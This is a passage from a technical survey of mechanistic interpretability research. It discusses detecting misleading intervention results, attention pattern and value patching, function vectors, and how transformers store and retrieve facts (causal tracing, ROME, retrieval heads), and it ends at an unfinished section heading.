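In Liu and Chen's tests, measuring how far the altered state lies from natural ones did not reliably detect these cases. They tried two standard distances, one to the nearest natural state and one to a surface fitted through nearby natural states. They scored each by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. The scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task and never exceeded 0.62 on the other. The wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural states than the genuine ones, perhaps because a small change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while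 the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

Their alternative examines the MLP neurons that come after the intervention. They recorded each neuron's range of activations on natural prompts with the same answer, then repeated the intervention with every neuron confined to its range and measured how much the logit difference fell. Suppose the logit difference is typically 3 on natural prompts, and an intervention produces 4, which falls to 0.5 when the neurons are confined. The loss is 3.5, about 1.2 times the typical difference, so the decision relied heavily on activations outside the natural ranges.

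This clamping test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left their natural ranges. The test looks for this kind of activity, so these scores are more an upper bound than a fair measure of its performance. When the planted pathway kept every neuron within its range, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the later activations closer to natural combinations before clamping raised most of these scores to between 0.73 and 0.85, but the score on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B was still at chance.

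The planted models also show how often a search uses a shortcut. When the planted pathways were of the more visible kinds, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes on the pronoun task got most of their margin from them. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model's own signal is strong, the share was 0.2 to 7 percent. Penalising unnatural downstream activity during the search cut the share on the pronoun task in GPT-2 small from nearly all to under 5 percent.

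Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to unmodified models, this time including the indirect-object task. They flagged a success if clamping removed more than one typical margin. They flagged at most 0.8 percent of successes from ordinary interventions, including whole-state patches and DAS, in any model and task, and 0.0 percent of those from whole-state patches.

They also ran a restricted search that had to avoid the direction DAS had found and the main directions in which natural states vary, so a success could mean that the search had found another route. In Pythia-6.9B, excluding one main direction left 2,232 successes, and the test flagged none of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement, and 47 of 155 when the search had to avoid four main directions. All the flagged cases involved patches to the last position in layer 20. Liu and Chen call them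 candidates because there is no way to check which mechanism is genuine in an unmodified model, and because later layers may compensate for the clamping.

The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways the test can detect. At the same threshold in the planted models, the test detected 80 to 94 percent of the wrong-mechanism successes in which individual neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6 percent of those in which none did.

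### What carries over to attention heads

Most of these findings concern learned directions. Those of Tanyel and Ayvaz and of Liu and Chen are in the residual stream, and those in the disputed cases of Makelov and colleagues are in MLP activations. Patching a head's whole output uses no trained direction, so a training objective cannot inflate its effect. It also can't link a disconnected part of the output to a dormant one, because it replaces both with values that occurred together in a real run. A head in GPT-2 small also ordinarily lacks the large disconnected space of an MLP layer, because it expands 64 numbers to 768, while the MLP layer compresses 3,072 to 768.

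Wu and colleagues searched for directions inside single heads. For name position, no direction in any one head of layer 8 changed the model's preferred name, while a direction in the layer's combined attention output changed it in about 48 percent of cases. They conclude that the signal is spread across heads. However, their measure counts only changed answers, so a head that shifted the logit difference without changing the answer would also score zero.

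Patching a whole head can still create an unnatural state, because the head's output comes from one prompt and everything around it comes from another. Liu and Chen ran the closest test. They replaced the entire residual stream at one position, which mixes the two prompts less finely, and did not patch or ablate individual heads. They also clamped only MLP neurons at the last position, so their test does not cover pathways through attention, where Tanyel and Ayvaz found more than half of the excess.

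Ablations carry a similar risk. A backup head that is idle until the main heads are missing fits Grant and colleagues' definition of a hidden pathway. Optimal ablation is the ablation method most similar to DAS, because it trains its replacement value. If the model still answers correctly after an ablation, a researcher can repeat the ablation while holding later attention patterns at their values from the unablated model. If the model then answers incorrectly, its earlier correct answer depended on a change in where later heads attend.

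## Carrying information and routing it

Replacing an attention head's whole output can change both where the head reads from and what it writes from there. A researcher has to change these separately to learn whether the head held an answer or only determined which answer reached the end of the prompt.

A component carries information if its output contains the content that determines the model's answer. It routes information if it controls which existing content reaches a particular position or a later computation.

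### Four roles behind the same loss

Suppose a model reads the prompt "Anna lives in Paris and Ben lives in Rome. Anna lives in the city of". At the final "of", one head gives "Paris" an attention weight of 0.9 and "Rome" a weight of 0.1. Before weighting, the head's output from each city's position adds 4 to that city's logit. After weighting, the head adds 3.6 to the "Paris" logit and 0.4 to the "Rome" logit, a 3.2 advantage for "Paris". If no later component changes its output in response, zero-ablating the head removes exactly this advantage.

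A researcher who sees only the loss of 3.2 can't tell which of four roles the head has:

- Storing: the head's own weights supply the city, as when it turns "Eiffel Tower" into "Paris".
- Moving: the head copies a city that the prompt or an earlier layer has already put at the source position.
- Selecting: several cities are available, and the head's queries and keys determine which one it copies.
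- Upkeep: the head writes much the same thing on every prompt, and later layers need it to compute properly.

A head that stores or moves the city carries it, and a head that selects is routing. The head in the Anna example moves and selects, so it does both. Upkeep is neither carrying nor routing. One form of upkeep may be deleting what earlier layers wrote, which would free space in the residual stream for later layers. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads do this.

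### Swapping the pattern or the values

Write the head's output as Σ αₛvₛ, where αₛ is its attention weight on source s and vₛ is what it would write from there at full weight. If α′ and v′ come from a run on a second prompt, a researcher can replace either half:

pattern patch = Σ α′ₛvₛ

value patch = Σ αₛv′ₛ

The table shows the advantage that the head gives "Paris" on the Anna prompt after each patch, for three choices of second prompt.

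| Second prompt | Whole output | Pattern only | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about Ben instead | −3.2 | −3.2 | +3.2 |
| Swaps the two cities | −3.2 | +3.2 | −3.2 |
| Does both | +3.2 | −3.2 | −3.2 |

Asking about Ben changes only where the head attends. The values at "Paris" and "Rome" stay the same because the prompts differ only after both cities, and tokens can't attend to later ones. Swapping the cities changes the values at those positions but not where the head attends. When the second prompt makes both changes, they cancel, so patching the head's whole output has no effect. A researcher who tried only that patch would detect neither change.

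These patches can be more selective. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, replaces values only at chosen source tokens. It also uses a key patch, which recomputes a head's attention to the image using keys from another run while keeping the head's own query and values. This tests whether attention moved because the keys at the source tokens changed or because the query at the reading position changed. In the Anna example, asking about Ben changes the query but not the keys at the two cities.

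Neither half-patch can show whether a head stores a fact or only moves it, since both roles depend on the value-output path. To tell them apart, the researcher has to delete the city from the source vector and leave the landmark. The head can then still produce "Paris" only if it stores the fact. This test is hard to run cleanly because it requires finding the part of the vector that represents the city.

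The next table gives the predicted results for a head with a single role. The predictions assume that the second prompt calls for "Rome" and differs from the first only in what the role depends on, and that later layers don't compensate.

| Role | Zero ablation | Whole output | Pattern only | Values only | City deleted at source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | loses 3.2 | favours Rome | no change | favours Rome | no change |
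| Moving | loses 3.2 | favours Rome | no change | favours Rome | loses the city |
| Selecting | loses 3.2 | favours Rome | favours Rome | no change | depends on the values |
| Upkeep | loses 3.2 | no change | no change | no change | no change |

### What the split patches find in trained models

In a stricter version of the test, each patch should produce a different answer. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) used lists of links. In one run, the model has to find what follows C, and the list contains C→D. In another, it has to find what follows A, and the list contains A→B and C→E. The second run normally gives B. Patching the head's attention pattern from the first run into the second should make the head look up C in the second list, which gives E. Patching in the head's whole output from the first run should give D.

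The test used two looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. One was a small model trained to follow paths through graphs. The other was Ouro-2.6B, a language model lightly fine-tuned to track who holds a letter after a series of handovers. Patching the attention pattern of one head in the small model produced E in 77.8 percent of cases, and patching its output produced D in 80.9 percent. For sixteen selected heads in Ouro, the figures were 71.1 and 93.8 percent. These heads therefore select an entry and move whatever it contains.

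Wu, Hu and Zhang also trained a linear layer to alter Ouro's internal state between loops. With this steering, Ouro correctly answered 251 of 256 questions about eight handovers, and without it none. Patching only the steered run's attention patterns into the unsteered run produced 248 correct answers, while patching only the values produced none. In the small model, patching the patterns raised accuracy from 39.2 to 61.6 percent, compared with 99.7 percent under full steering, so the altered state must also have worked in some other way there.

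The values can matter more than the attention pattern even when the pattern shifts. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares runs in which an evidence effect is high with runs in which it is low. In one condition, the tested heads' attention to the relevant part of the prompt differed by 0.42 between the runs. Patching only the pattern scored 0.35 for recovering the effect, while patching only what the heads wrote scored 0.88. In another condition, both patches had substantial effects.

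A head's attention can also stay the same while the information it carries changes. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines vision-language models that answer either from an image or from prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads it classifies gave the image 19 to 24 percentage points more attention when the answer came from the image. In PaliGemma, the corresponding heads attended strongly to the image in both cases, and their attention barely changed, so the difference there probably lies in the content they read.

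A researcher can also set the attention weights by hand. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests whether models can report the position where researchers injected an activation. It identifies "router heads" whose outputs matter for the report, then forces all their attention onto a different position without directly altering the values. In all three models, the forced position became the most common answer. The heads could supply that position's label from the ordinary content there, so naming it did not require the injected activation.

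### Readable information and the routes that use it

Attention knockout doesn't separate routing from content, because blocking an edge removes whatever would have travelled along it. When Sharma and colleagues blocked attention to the matching bracket, their bracket models lost nearly all accuracy on distant pairs. They then used patching to find out what this edge carries. They changed the type of the matching opening bracket, so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket, and restored the original activation at the closing position. Restoring it before the second layer's attention recovered nothing, while restoring it immediately afterward recovered everything. The second result is guaranteed, because no later attention layer can bring in the wrong type. The first is informative because it shows that the bracket type had not reached the closing position before that attention step.

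When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the heads' queries and keys, attention to the matching bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89, from nearly 1. This is evidence that the heads use nesting depth and distance to compute where to attend. Deleting such directions from the residual stream may have had so little effect because the probes read the stream after the final layer, too late for a deletion to change where any head attends.

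They repeated the knockout in equally small models trained to make a verb agree with its subject. In three of four models, blocking the edge from subject to verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also used the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked the edge in both layers.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested a case where the information a probe finds at a position differs from the information that leaves it. They trained three ten-layer transformers to extract a digit from a number N written in base B. The position D counts from zero at the right, and the answer is

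⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, Bᴰ is 16 and N/Bᴰ is about 15.94, which rounds down to 15. Dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15. The models answered correctly for 99.83 percent of new combinations of number and base. Probes at the token for D recovered Bᴰ almost perfectly and explained 96 percent of the variance in N/Bᴰ. These results look like those of a model working through the formula step by step, although probes could already read some of these quantities before training.

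Darade and Thorat then replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read from D's position with those from a second prompt that differed in only one of the three inputs. When N or B differed, the models kept their original answer every time. When D differed, they gave the second prompt's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The answer positions therefore took only D from the state at D's position, although that state also contained quantities that depend on N and B. Because the patch replaced both keys and values, it doesn't show whether D affected where the answer positions attended, what they received, or both.

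The knockouts also suggest that the models transfer D early. Blocking attention from the answer positions to D in the first two layers cut accuracy to 73 percent, while blocking it in the last six left accuracy at 99.75 percent. A search for a sparse circuit found mostly separate routes for N, B and D, which met at the answer positions. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens there, so the models may still do the division and rounding at the end. Their result is evidence against the idea that the models divide and round at D's position and then send on the quotient.

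### Can a head's state change the task?

In these small models, researchers know what information to look for. In a general language model, they often infer a head's role from several weaker tests. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether heads that pass three common tests also pass a fourth:

1. Necessity: ablating the head damages one kind of task more than others.
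2. Decodability: a probe can read task information from the head's output.
3. Same-prompt repair: restoring the head's original output undoes the damage from ablating it.
4. Cross-prompt transfer: moving the output into a prompt that requests a different operation makes the model perform the first prompt's operation.

Quirke tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times, with 25 short-answer questions of each kind. For each model and task, Quirke zero-ablated every head in turn and chose the five whose removal did the most selective damage.

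The time questions in Qwen, which ask what time it is some number of hours before or after a given time, looked like a promising case. Damage is the drop in the log-probability of the right answer, measured in nats. A drop of 1 nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

| Test in Qwen | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the five selected heads | 1.875 nats of damage on time questions | at most 0.486 on any other task |
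| Restore the leading head at prompt positions | repairs 0.82 of its damage | 0.06 at answer positions |
| Move its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt | log-probability of the first prompt's answer rises by 1.209 | rises by 1.338 when both prompts request the same operation |

Probes could also distinguish the kinds of task from the selected heads' outputs, with 77 to 91 percent accuracy in Qwen. The control in the last row undermines the idea that the leading head signals the rest of the model to add, although the first three tests fit that idea. If the patch had transferred addition, it should have had a larger effect than a patch between two prompts that request the same operation, but its effect was slightly smaller. Other candidate answers and wrongly formatted ones also gained probability, so Quirke concludes that the head's output moved broad context from the first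 prompt. This is plausible for a head in the first layer, since the residual stream it reads contains only the initial token vectors.

In the other cases that Quirke singles out, transfer failed in different ways. Restoring one Llama head at prompt positions repaired 95 percent of the ablation damage on comparison questions, but moving its output into a prompt with the opposite comparison lowered the score of the first prompt's answer by 0.21. Restoring a Mistral head for dates repaired all the damage from ablating it, but its transfer effect was 0.001. Qwen's leading arithmetic head mattered almost entirely at the answer positions, and in a broader test, ablating it harmed answers to time questions about as much as answers to arithmetic questions.

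The evidence has large gaps. Quirke ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and did not compute full confidence intervals for those results. The checks that the method can detect a successful transfer are also weak. In Qwen, adding a task vector raised success on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt did not specify the task, but success stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly called for the opposite. In a toy model trained to add and subtract, an override succeeded in only one of three training runs, raising success from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for a random control. Both checks altered the residual stream, so neither shows that replacing a head's output could override an instruction, even if the head carried the operation.

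Redundancy could also explain the failures, since a subtraction prompt still contains the word "before", which every other head can read. The results are therefore stronger evidence that no single head acts as a switch than that these heads carry no information about the task.

### Function vectors: head outputs that do transfer

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found head outputs that can transfer a task to another prompt. They used prompts that show a task through examples, such as "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", where the model has to infer that it should give the opposite. Their method has four steps:

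1. Average each head's output at the last position over many prompts for one task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task, insert one head's average output, and measure how much the right answer gains in probability.
3. Average this gain over many tasks and select the heads with the largest gains. In GPT-J, a model of six billion parameters, they selected 10 of 448 heads.
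4. Add up the selected heads' average outputs for the task. The sum is its function vector.

They then added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions the model could answer with ten proper examples.

| Model | No examples | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
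| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed "The word 'x' means" with the opposite of x 55 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent without it.

A function vector carries the task, but it can't carry the answer for a new word, because it is an average over prompts about other words. Later layers have to combine it with the word in the current prompt. Todd and colleagues found that the vector's effect dropped sharply when they added it in late layers, which fits this explanation. They also converted the antonym vector into token scores and built a new vector that reproduced the top 100 scores. The new vector achieved 4.8 percent accuracy, compared with 48.2 percent for the original, so the original is more than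 a list of likely answers.

Some function vectors represent selecting a word separately from transforming it. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", subtracted the one for "copy the first item", and added the one for "copy the last item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J gave the capital of the last country 60 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when it had ten examples and no vector. The same arithmetic failed for other tasks. When the task was to translate the last word into French, GPT-J was right 6 percent of the time with the resulting vector, compared with 45 percent with examples.

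Later work supports the view that such vectors start a computation. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks in six models of roughly eight billion parameters, with vectors built from differences in the residual stream instead of sums of head outputs. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector produced correct answers that could not be decoded with the model's own output matrix from any intermediate layer before the vector was added. The reverse occurred in only 3. A more flexible probe found the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, so some of the information was already there in a less accessible form.

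Two differences between the function vector experiments and Quirke's may explain their different results. A function vector combines many heads and averages away the details of individual prompts, whereas Quirke moved the output of one to five heads from a single prompt. Todd and colleagues also added their vectors to prompts with no clear task, while Quirke's target prompts stated a competing task. In Qwen, a task vector worked only when there was no opposing instruction, which suggests that the second difference matters.

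### What a head contains depends on the comparison

Todd and colleagues identified their attention heads by comparing prompts that contained proper examples with prompts that contained shuffled ones. Both kinds of prompt have the same format, so the comparison can't show whether a head's output also depends on format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, presented seven relations, including opposites and synonyms, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. In four Llama and Qwen models, a relation's function vector from open questions was nearly perpendicular to its function vector from multiple-choice questions.

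One example is a prompt that mixes opposites with French translations and ends with "salty". In Llama 3.1 70B, an antonym vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. An antonym vector from French examples favoured the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and one from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The vectors contained both the antonym relation and the form the answer should take.

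Opiełka and colleagues then selected heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation across formats. In each model, none of the top five was also a top-five function-vector head. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whatever the format of the examples, though their effects were generally smaller than those of function vectors from a matching format. So which heads "contain" the idea of an opposite depends on whether researchers look for an effect on the answer or for a representation that stays the same across formats.

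The Anna example has the same ambiguity. The head looks like a selector if the second prompt asks about Ben, but like a carrier if it swaps the cities. Each description is correct for its own comparison. A head's output can also be content at one stage and routing at the next. For example, the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit carry the position of the repeated name, which steers the name movers away from that name.

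A single head may not be the right unit to describe. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into simpler parts and finds that most query and key parts span every head in a layer, which it treats as weak evidence that heads compute attention jointly. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines transformers that must track several independent hidden factors. The residual stream kept the factors separate, but some heads contributed to several factors, and some factors needed several heads. Training constrained only the heads' combined contribution, so individual heads could look uninterpretable while the group did what theory predicted. If pattern and value patches give an unclear result for one head, it is worth repeating them on all the heads in the layer together.

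## Stored facts: what interventions on attention have shown

Most of the evidence on where language models store facts comes from prompts like "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model should continue with "Seattle". On the standard account, MLP layers store the fact and attention moves it to the end of the prompt. Two experiments from 2022 and 2023, one that restored activations and one that blocked attention, support this account, but neither shows that the attention heads only move what the MLP layers supply.

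### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of denoising that they call causal tracing. They added random noise to the token vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle". They then restored the clean activation at one position and layer and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

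When Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced this prompt in GPT-J for *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. On average, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, almost half. For the Space Needle, that token is "le", because the tokenizer splits "Needle" in two. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

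Restoring MLP outputs alone at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs alone recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

The researchers also tested how an early state at the subject has its effect. They restored the state but froze the later MLP outputs at that position to their values from the noisy run. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not cause this loss. The effect of an early state therefore seems to depend on further processing by the middle MLP layers. However, the frozen values were computed from the noisy subject, so they may also have interfered with the restored state.

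From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers receive a vector that identifies the Space Needle and add stored properties to it, and that attention in higher layers then copies the sum to the end of the prompt.

The evidence for the first half of this proposal is weaker than it seemed in 2022, because the MLP peak shrank when Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject's words instead of adding noise. The evidence for the second half was always weak, because restoring a head's output at "of" brings back "Seattle" whether the head copied it from "le" or supplied it from its own weights. The 1.6 points for attention at the subject don't support the second half either, since they measure the effect of what heads write there, not at the end.

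### Blocking the route from the subject

A year later, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used attention knockout to find out when information reaches the last position. The study tested about 1,200 prompts in each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. In the Space Needle example, the experiment would stop "of" from attending to "The Space Needle" in all heads of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL, or five in GPT-J.

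Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which state the relation ("is in the city of"), reduced it by 35 to 45 percent, and the effect was largest in earlier layers. Information about the kind of answer needed apparently reaches the last position before information about the subject does. The order was the same in prompts that mention the relation before the subject.

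Geva and colleagues converted the subject's vector into token scores with the model's output matrix and examined the top 50 tokens to see what the vector contains by then. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "armor". They then measured what share of the 50 tokens occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share approached 50 percent in the upper layers, much higher than at the other positions they examined. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP outputs at the subject cut the share by about 88 percent, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30 percent. Zeroing the outputs of ten layers is a drastic intervention, but the difference is large enough to suggest that early MLP layers supply much of the information about the subject. The result also places this process earlier in the network than Meng and colleagues had.

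Geva and colleagues then checked what attention delivers to the last position. They counted an extraction when the top token in an attention layer's output matched the model's final answer. The table shows how often this happened in at least one layer of GPT-2 XL.

| What the last position can attend to | Prompts with an extraction |
|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% |
| Only the last subject token and itself | 44.4% |
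| Everything except the relation | 31.5% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% |
| Only the first token | 0% |

MLP layers at the last position produced the answer in this sense on 31.3 percent of prompts, often after an attention layer had already done so.

Later experiments found signs of two explanations for the 30.2 percent that remains without the subject. Information about the Space Needle may already have reached "is" or "city", from which "of" can still read it. Some heads may also favour common answers to the relation, such as large cities, whatever the subject.

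### What the extracting heads contribute

In the cases where Geva and colleagues saw an extraction, the attention layer did more than pass along the top candidate from the subject's vector. The answer ranked about 1,000th in that vector on average, out of roughly 50,000 tokens, but first in the attention output. If the heads had only copied a finished answer, such as "Seattle", it should already have scored highly in the subject's vector.

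They also found signs of the facts in the heads' weights. For each head, they worked out which tokens its value-output path would favour when applied to the subject's bare token vectors. In 30.2 percent of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, at least one head had the right answer among its ten strongest associations for a subject token. In GPT-2 XL, these associations were spread over 150 heads, most of them in layers 24 to 45, and some heads contained hundreds of associations.

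This is evidence that attention weights contain facts, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on them. The heads normally receive a vector that many earlier layers have changed, so their response to a bare token vector only approximates what they do in the model. The rank of 1,000 is also ambiguous, because the vector may already contain "Seattle" in a form that the output matrix decodes poorly. In that case, the head would convert a stored answer into a more readable form instead of supplying it.

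Geva and colleagues came close to testing the heads with the city removed from the vector they read. They gave later attention layers the subject's vector from an early layer, before most of the enrichment. Extraction fell by up to 50 percent, so attention depends heavily on what the earlier layers add, but it could still produce many answers without the full enrichment. Some of those answers may have come from the heads' weights, and others from subject information at other positions.

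Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked at individual heads, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. They computed each head's direct effect on the answer and split it by the token the head was reading. They found four contributions at the last position:

- Subject heads read the subject and raise the scores of its properties.
- Relation heads read the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as countries.
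- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers also raise many possible answers to the relation, without favouring the right one.

A subject head tends to produce the same property even when the prompt is about a different one. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads depend just as little on the subject. Patching the leading relation heads did not reduce the model's performance on average.

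The right answer scores highest because it is the only candidate that both groups boost. The invented numbers below show how this could work for the Space Needle.

| Candidate | Subject heads | Relation heads and MLPs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| tower | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Chicago | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Without the relation heads and MLPs, "Seattle" and "tower" tie at 3, so the model may give the wrong answer. A researcher could easily conclude that the missing components held the fact, although they contain nothing about the Space Needle. Anyone who measured only the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Chicago" would see it stay at 3 and conclude that the components did nothing. Chughtai and colleagues make a similar complaint about the indirect-object circuit, which explains how GPT-2 small picks one name over another but not why it produces a name at all.

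These results suggest that a head's value-output path helps select information, rather than only carrying what the attention pattern selects. All the properties of the Space Needle are in one vector at "le", so when a head attends to "le", its value-output path determines whether the city, the architect or the height comes through. One head in Pythia-2.8b extracts "basketball" but no other sport, and another extracts countries, currencies and cities. Such a path selects information from within a vector, but may not have stored any of it.

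The study used a small set of hand-written prompts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens, though the correct answer usually ranked first. Most of the evidence comes from direct effects, so it doesn't show how much other components would compensate if a head were missing.

### How a value-output path could store a fact

In principle, a single matrix can hold many facts. Let kᵢ be a vector of length 1 for subject *i* and uᵢ a vector for its answer. A linear associative memory adds up one term for each fact:

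W = Σᵢ uᵢ kᵢᵀ

Multiplying W by the vector for the Space Needle, kⱼ, gives

W kⱼ = uⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (kᵢ·kⱼ) uᵢ

The first term is "Seattle". The others are interference from the remaining facts, and they stay small if the subjects' vectors are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors with many dimensions usually are. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows that such a *d* × *d* matrix can store about *d*² associations, apart from logarithmic factors, and that an MLP layer with *m* neurons can store about *md*. Both capacities grow almost in proportion to the number of weights. The paper confirms this by training small memories of both kinds.

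W_O W_V is a matrix of this type, although a single head's small inner dimension limits it. The same paper proves, for an artificial recall task, that a one-layer transformer can store the facts in its attention value matrices or in its MLP, and can trade off between the two. In a standard GPT layer, the MLP has about four times as many weights as the value and output matrices together. If capacity were proportional to the number of weights, attention could hold about a fifth of the facts. This is a rough estimate of capacity, and a trained model may store much less there.

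Work on artificial fact stores has to guard against the same possibility. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes MLPs that hold a chosen set of facts and tests whether a transformer built around them uses that store or memorises the facts in its attention weights. After four changes to the standard design, the transformers used the MLP more than 99 percent of the time, by the paper's measure. One change froze the value and output matrices so that attention passed vectors on without transforming them. The four changes were sufficient together, but this doesn't show that freezing the matrices was necessary. Even so, the design partly built in the division of labour that the standard account expects.

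### Editing a fact does not show where it was

Meng and colleagues had a second argument for storage in MLP layers, which was that they could rewrite a fact there. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as an associative memory. Let k\* be the layer's hidden activation at the end of "Space Needle", and v\* an output that makes the model answer "Paris". The new matrix is

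Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises how the hidden activations vary over Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For another subject with activation *k*, the output changes in proportion to (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ*k*, which is small if the two subjects have little in common. The edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time on a standard set of 10,000 edits in GPT-2 XL.

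A successful edit is weaker evidence for the location than it seems, because gradient descent chooses v\* to make the model output "Paris" while keeping the model's general description of the subject steady. The edit shows that the layer's output can determine the model's answer, but not that "Seattle" came from that layer before the edit.

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work better at layers with large tracing effects, as they should if tracing finds where a fact is stored and if it is best to edit a fact where it is stored. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one through the MLP layers, and then edited it at nine layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. The common editing methods operate on layers 4 to 9, yet they changed many facts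 that tracing placed outside those layers.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. ROME succeeded so often at every layer except the last that there was little left to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, with four editing methods in all. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most with an artificial task that closely imitates causal tracing, in which the edit must make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

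This refutes the assumption that a fact's tracing peak identifies the best layer to edit. It also means that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact is stored. Much of the rest of causal tracing still holds. Hase and colleagues still accept that early and middle MLP layers at the last subject token play an important part in recall, and they note that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. Tracing and editing results can both be right about the same model because, in their view, tracing shows which vectors contain the information during a run, while editing shows where a change can override it.

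They suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, and that training happens to put it in some of them. An edit at one layer would then override what five or ten others contribute. One difficulty they see is that swapping layers in a transformer usually does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream. But Meng and colleagues had cited an experiment in which reordering layers did little harm.

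The comparison says nothing about storage in attention, because all the edits changed MLP weights.

### When the prompt contains the fact

In the examples so far, the model has had to supply "Seattle" from its weights. If the prompt begins "The city of Denver has bought the Space Needle and rebuilt it downtown", the model can copy "Denver" instead, and other attention heads become important.

In 2024, Wenhao Wu and colleagues searched for these heads by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking a question about it. They scored each head by how often it attended most strongly to the token the model was about to copy. They found that fewer than 5 percent of heads did this regularly, and they called these retrieval heads. Removing them made models miss the hidden sentence and give made-up answers, while removing the same number of other heads did little harm. Removing retrieval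 heads also did less harm on questions that the models could answer from memory.

That contrast rules out general damage as the main explanation and shows that two failures to name a city can have different causes. A model without its retrieval heads may fail to name Denver but still be able to name Seattle. Those heads find a token in the prompt and carry it to the end, but they store neither city.

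Also in 2024, Zhuoran Jin and colleagues used path patching to look for the heads that determine which answer a model gives when its weights and the prompt disagree. They found two groups in the later layers: memory heads, which promoted the answer from the weights, and context heads, which promoted the answer from the prompt. Across eight models, removing the context heads raised the use of memory by 44 percent, and removing the memory heads raised the use of the prompt by 38.5 percent. An earlier study, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, had scaled one head's value vector up or down instead of removing the head. This was enough to make the model choose the prompt's answer 88 percent of the time.

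A head called a "memory head" may not store the fact itself, because a subject head that reads "Seattle" from a vector that MLP layers filled in would promote the remembered answer just as well.

### Facts that the model has but does not reach

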